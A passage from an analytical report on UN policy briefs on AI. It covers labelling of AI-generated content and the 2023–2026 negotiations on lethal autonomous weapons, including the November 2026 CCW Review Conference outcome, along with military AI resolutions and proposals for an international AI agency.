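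Governments adopted the Global Digital Compact three months later. Its passages on information integrity mention neither the code nor the Principles, but they address some of the same issues.

| Subject | Brief 8 | Global Principles | Adopted Compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content | General call for urgent measures | Labels, watermarks and certificates of authenticity | Call on companies to use safeguards in training, labels and watermarks |
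| Independent audits of AI models | Absent | Requested, with public results | Absent |
| Business models that depend on engagement | Platforms should move away from them | Companies should re-evaluate them | Absent |
| Researchers' access to platform data | Requested | Requested in more detail | Call on platforms to provide it |
| Checks on compliance | Possible independent observatory | Audits that companies commission | No observatory |

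Governments agreed to more concrete wording on AI-generated content than Guterres had proposed in brief 8, but its practical value is uncertain. Labels can help people trace where content came from, but Hackenburg and colleagues cited earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Propagandists can also choose tools that don't add labels.

The United Nations text is firmer about what governments themselves will do. By 2030 they are to introduce teaching on how to judge online information, strengthen independent and public media, and improve access to reliable information in crises. Governments also encourage UN agencies to study how false information affects development goals.

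This work extended to climate policy in November 2024, when Brazil, the UN and UNESCO launched the Global Initiative for Information Integrity on Climate Change. A year later, a group of governments endorsed a declaration on the subject at the COP30 climate summit in Belém. Neither the initiative nor the declaration places binding duties on AI companies. The Principles are also voluntary. The UN urged organisations to commit to them publicly but created no independent body to check whether they followed them.

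## Brief 9: A New Agenda for Peace, autonomous weapons and military AI

In brief 9, *A New Agenda for Peace* (2023), Guterres proposed that governments conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. He also raised the possibility of a new global body to deal with AI's dangers to peace and security. Governments missed the treaty deadline, and in November 2026 they gave themselves until 2028 to work out an instrument that may or may not be legally binding.

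### The AI passages in Action 11

The 35-page brief covers subjects including nuclear weapons, peacekeeping and Security Council reform. Guterres divided his proposals into twelve actions, and AI comes under Action 11, on preventing the "weaponization of emerging domains". In paragraph 72 he warned that terrorists can easily obtain new technologies, that these technologies may be inaccurate or biased, that people may lose control of them, and that they could interact dangerously with nuclear weapons. Paragraph 73 deals with cyberattacks, 74 with outer space, 75 with autonomous weapons and 76 with AI in general.

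Autonomous weapons were already a familiar subject at the UN. Thirty-three governments sent written suggestions for the brief, and eleven of them, including China, France and Russia, raised autonomous weapons, military AI or other new technology, according to *UN Secretary-General calls for new international law*, a response to the brief by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups. The coalition also counted about 90 states that wanted a legal instrument.

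### A ban for some weapons and rules for the rest

Guterres proposed a treaty with two tiers. The first would prohibit lethal autonomous weapons that "function without human control or oversight" and that cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law. This law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage they expect. The second tier would regulate all other autonomous weapons.

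| Invented weapon | Human control or oversight after launch | Possible to use lawfully? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones that spend a week in a crowded city, out of radio contact, killing anyone their software classifies as a fighter | None | No, because the software cannot reliably tell fighters from civilians | Prohibited |
| An underwater vehicle that waits in a remote part of the sea and sinks warships it recognises by their sound | None | Yes, if it can reliably recognise enemy warships | Regulated |
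| A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while an officer watches and can stop it | Oversight by the officer | Yes | Regulated |

The underwater vehicle could kill a hundred sailors without anyone approving the attack, yet it meets only one of the two conditions for a ban. In paragraph 75, however, Guterres called machines with the "power and discretion to take lives" without human involvement morally repugnant and said international law should prohibit them. That description fits the underwater vehicle, so he condemned a wider class of weapons than the two conditions would ban.

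Guterres may instead have meant that weapons without human control can never comply with the law. In that case, the second condition exempts no weapons from the ban, and the underwater vehicle is banned too. He also did not define "control" or "oversight", so a navy could argue that it exercised control when it chose the area, the type of target and the length of the mission.

If both conditions apply, the ban adds little to existing law, which already forbids weapons that cannot distinguish civilians from combatants. It would still have some value because governments now review the legality of their own new weapons, usually in secret, and a treaty could publicly establish which designs are unacceptable. But most of the practical effect would come from the rules in the second tier, and the brief gives no detail on them.

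The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, had made more detailed recommendations in 2021. It recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict and those designed or used to attack people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on the type of target and the area and duration of use, along with human supervision and the ability to intervene. Its ban is easier to apply in one respect, because an inspector can more easily determine what a weapon is meant to attack than whether every possible use of it would be unlawful.

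### The deadline and the consensus rule

Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, repeated the call in a joint appeal on 5 October 2023. They asked governments to start negotiations on a binding treaty and finish them by 2026, the same deadline as in the brief. Some later reports, including ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), instead describe 2026 as Guterres's deadline for starting negotiations.

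The most important talks took place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. The parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons in 2016. In November 2023, four months after the brief, they told the group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", as dig.watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* quotes the mandate. The instrument could therefore be a treaty or voluntary guidelines. The group had until the Convention's Review Conference in November 2026 to report, so even a successful report would have left almost no time to negotiate a treaty that year.

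Decisions under the Convention need consensus, so any one party can block them. The General Assembly decides by majority, and supporters of a treaty used its votes to show how isolated their opponents were. In December 2023, 152 states voted for the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons and four voted against, including Russia and India. A second resolution a year later passed by 166 votes to 3 and set up consultations in New York. In November 2025, 156 states supported a third in the Assembly's disarmament committee and five opposed it, including the United States, which had voted for the first. None of these resolutions started treaty negotiations or committed the states that voted for them to accept binding rules.

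Governments also dropped the deadline from the Pact for the Future, which they adopted in September 2024. They promised to advance the Geneva discussions "with urgency" and to aim for an instrument, again without prejudging its nature, but they did not promise a ban or a treaty. Russia and the United States could accept this wording because it added no commitments to the mandate they had already approved in Geneva.

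The experts nevertheless made progress. By December 2025, their working draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), provisionally defined a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. All three invented weapons could fall under this definition, including the ship's gun, since an officer who only watches does not intervene. The definition sets the scope of the experts' discussion but leaves open which weapons states should ban.

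Support for negotiating on the basis of this draft grew. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 states that were ready to do so, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a newsletter from a disarmament group that follows the talks. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70, of which 66 were parties to the Convention. Those 66 were still only about half of the parties, and a single objection can block a decision in this forum.

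On 5 September 2026 the experts agreed on a text by consensus. New Vision's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes it as a definition of these weapons and a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The text was not binding, but The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) reports that diplomats and arms control experts considered it the most substantial progress in more than ten years. The Review Conference still had to decide whether to turn it into a treaty.

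### Positions at the Review Conference

The Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it launch negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. The ICRC wanted governments to draft binding rules within a year, and Guterres and Pope Leo XIV supported the call. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that about 100 countries favoured binding rules. That is only slightly more than in 2023, when about 90 did.

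Supporters gave moral, legal and practical reasons. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm was wrong however good the technology became. She also pointed out that the law holds commanders responsible for the force they use and that nobody can hold a machine accountable. Commanders must judge whether an attack is lawful before they order it, and they cannot do this properly without knowing what the machine will attack. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, was more worried about proliferation. Autonomous weapons are much easier to buy or build than nuclear weapons, including for criminals. A treaty between states would not bind criminals, though it might reduce the supply of weapons that reach them.

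Russia and the United States both argue that existing law is sufficient. According to ABC News, they also want more freedom to develop these weapons, and the Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the United States also argued that autonomous functions could make strikes more accurate and so reduce harm to civilians. This is a serious answer to the claim that such weapons must be indiscriminate, but it does not answer Hinds's moral objection, which would apply even to a perfectly accurate machine. The US argument is also compatible with the second tier of Guterres's proposal, which would allow many autonomous weapons but regulate them.

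The two governments used different tactics. On the first day Russia objected to the agenda, and the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates met informally to get around its veto.

European governments disagreed about a treaty. Austria, Belgium and Ireland wanted to negotiate one, while France called for a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts. Germany supported an "international instrument", a term that leaves open whether it would be legally binding. Two EU diplomats said that Britain resisted binding rules, along with the United States, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. France and Germany may have been seeking something that the major military powers could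 accept, but their positions also meant that the treaty's supporters could not count on the EU's two largest members.

### What the conference decided

The delegates announced a compromise at 4:30 on the Saturday morning. The Group of Governmental Experts will "elaborate" an instrument under international humanitarian law and report back in 2028. The decision leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding. Brazil, Ireland, Belgium and Austria had softened their demands in the final hours because they feared getting nothing, according to a Brazilian diplomat.

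Some saw progress in the new mandate. The conference chair, Julien Thöni, said that states had agreed to start drafting an international instrument, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). The previous mandate covered only the elements of such an instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the decision a "significant achievement", though she conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty and that Guterres had hoped for a binding deal that year. Geo News quoted a diplomat at the talks who took comfort that a protocol, which would be a binding addition to the Convention, "remains a possibility".

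The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. Human Rights Watch called the result disappointing. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, complained that after more than a decade of talks, states had again settled for talking about the weapons while the weapons made atrocities possible.

The outcome is a failure by the standard of brief 9, because governments have neither adopted a treaty nor agreed that there should be one. The new mandate takes the talks a step further, but Russia and the United States gave up very little for it. They can still insist on voluntary guidelines in 2028 and use the consensus rule to block anything stronger.

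The treaty's supporters could negotiate outside the Convention, as governments frustrated with it did for the treaties that banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. A treaty on autonomous weapons could be stronger without needing the consent of countries that oppose it, but it would bind only those that joined. The United States, Russia and China have stayed out of both earlier treaties, and in 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty because they felt threatened by Russia.

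Two more years could matter a great deal if autonomous weapons spread quickly. Activists say drones that can choose and strike their own targets have already appeared in a few conflict zones, but not yet on a large scale. NPR reported that drones caused 80 per cent of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, according to the UN. Humans still control most such drones, so a ban on weapons without human control would not have prevented most of these deaths. The figure is better evidence of how quickly cheap weapons can change a war than of what autonomous weapons have done so far.

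### Other military uses of AI

A treaty on autonomous weapons would leave out many military AI systems. Software that analyses phone records and lists people to bomb does not select and attack targets by itself, because an officer makes the final decision. But if the officer has twenty seconds to approve each name, that decision may add little. Guterres addressed military AI more broadly in paragraph 76, where he wrote that AI was opaque, spread rapidly and often had unforeseen effects.

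Guterres made three recommendations. Governments should "urgently" develop national strategies for the responsible design and use of AI, in line with humanitarian and human rights law. They should develop norms, rules and principles for military AI through a multilateral process that involves industry, universities and civil society. Finally, they should agree on a global framework to regulate the use of AI and other data-driven technology in counter-terrorism and strengthen oversight of it. He set no deadline for any of them and did not ask for a treaty on military AI.

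The second recommendation has had the clearest follow-up. The Netherlands and South Korea had started a series of summits on responsible military AI in The Hague in February 2023, before the brief came out. They then took the subject to the General Assembly, which adopted its first resolution on military AI (79/239) in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. The Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle, from design to use, and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. In 2025 it adopted a further resolution arranging informal exchanges in Geneva for 2026.

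These resolutions passed easily because they required little of states. A late-2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command and control, a danger Guterres had mentioned in paragraph 72, was more divisive. More than 40 states abstained, and the United States and Russia voted against it. Both have nuclear weapons, so the Assembly's majority had little influence over the governments whose behaviour it wanted to change.

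### The idea of an international AI agency

Guterres had discussed a new AI institution before he published brief 9. At a press conference on 12 June 2023, he said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which he valued for its expertise and its limited regulatory powers. He added that only member states could create one. On 18 July, at the Security Council's first meeting on AI, he welcomed calls from some governments for a new UN entity and named three possible models: the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

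The same three bodies appear in paragraph 76 of the brief, released two days later. Guterres asked governments to consider how these bodies had developed and to design a "tailored approach" for AI. That approach should include the "possible creation" of a global body to reduce AI's risks to peace and security while using its benefits for development. He left the proposed body out of the formal recommendations that follow. The three existing bodies have very different powers, so the proposal could have led to anything from inspections to scientific reports.

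The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Governments declare their material, and inspectors verify the declarations with visits, cameras and seals. The agency can report violations to the Security Council. A similar agency for AI would need something physical to count, most plausibly the advanced chips and large data centres that companies use to train the most capable models. Finished models would be harder to track because people can copy them like any other file. The IAEA system also has a serious gap, because the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers choose which of their facilities to open to inspection. If an AI agency made a similar exception for the leading military AI powers, it would exempt the countries where inspection matters most.

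ICAO sets common standards for civil aviation, such as those for pilots' licences and aircraft safety. It audits how well governments supervise aviation, but national regulators license the pilots and ground the aircraft. The system works largely because airlines want to fly abroad, and a country can refuse to recognise certificates that fall below the international standard. A similar system for AI would involve common tests for advanced models, national regulators to enforce them, and the threat of losing access to foreign markets. But the treaty that created ICAO excludes military aircraft, so this model suits the civilian AI of brief 5 better than the military AI of brief 9.

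Since 1988 the IPCC has brought scientists together to assess published research on climate change. It has no regulatory power, but governments approve the summaries of its reports line by line. This approval gives the findings political weight but makes the process slow, and a full round of reports takes five years or more. The Scientific Panel on AI resembles the IPCC and has worked much faster. But the Compact behind it leaves out military AI, so the Panel does not fill the role in peace and security that Guterres had in mind.

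In its final report, the Advisory Body on AI considered a stronger institution but did not recommend one at that stage. It thought governments might need an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more acute. Waiting avoids building a large bureaucracy for dangers that may differ from what people expect, but such an agency would take years to build. In 1953, eight years after the bombing of Hiroshima, President Eisenhower proposed what became the IAEA. It opened in 1957, and comprehensive inspections began only in the 1970s.
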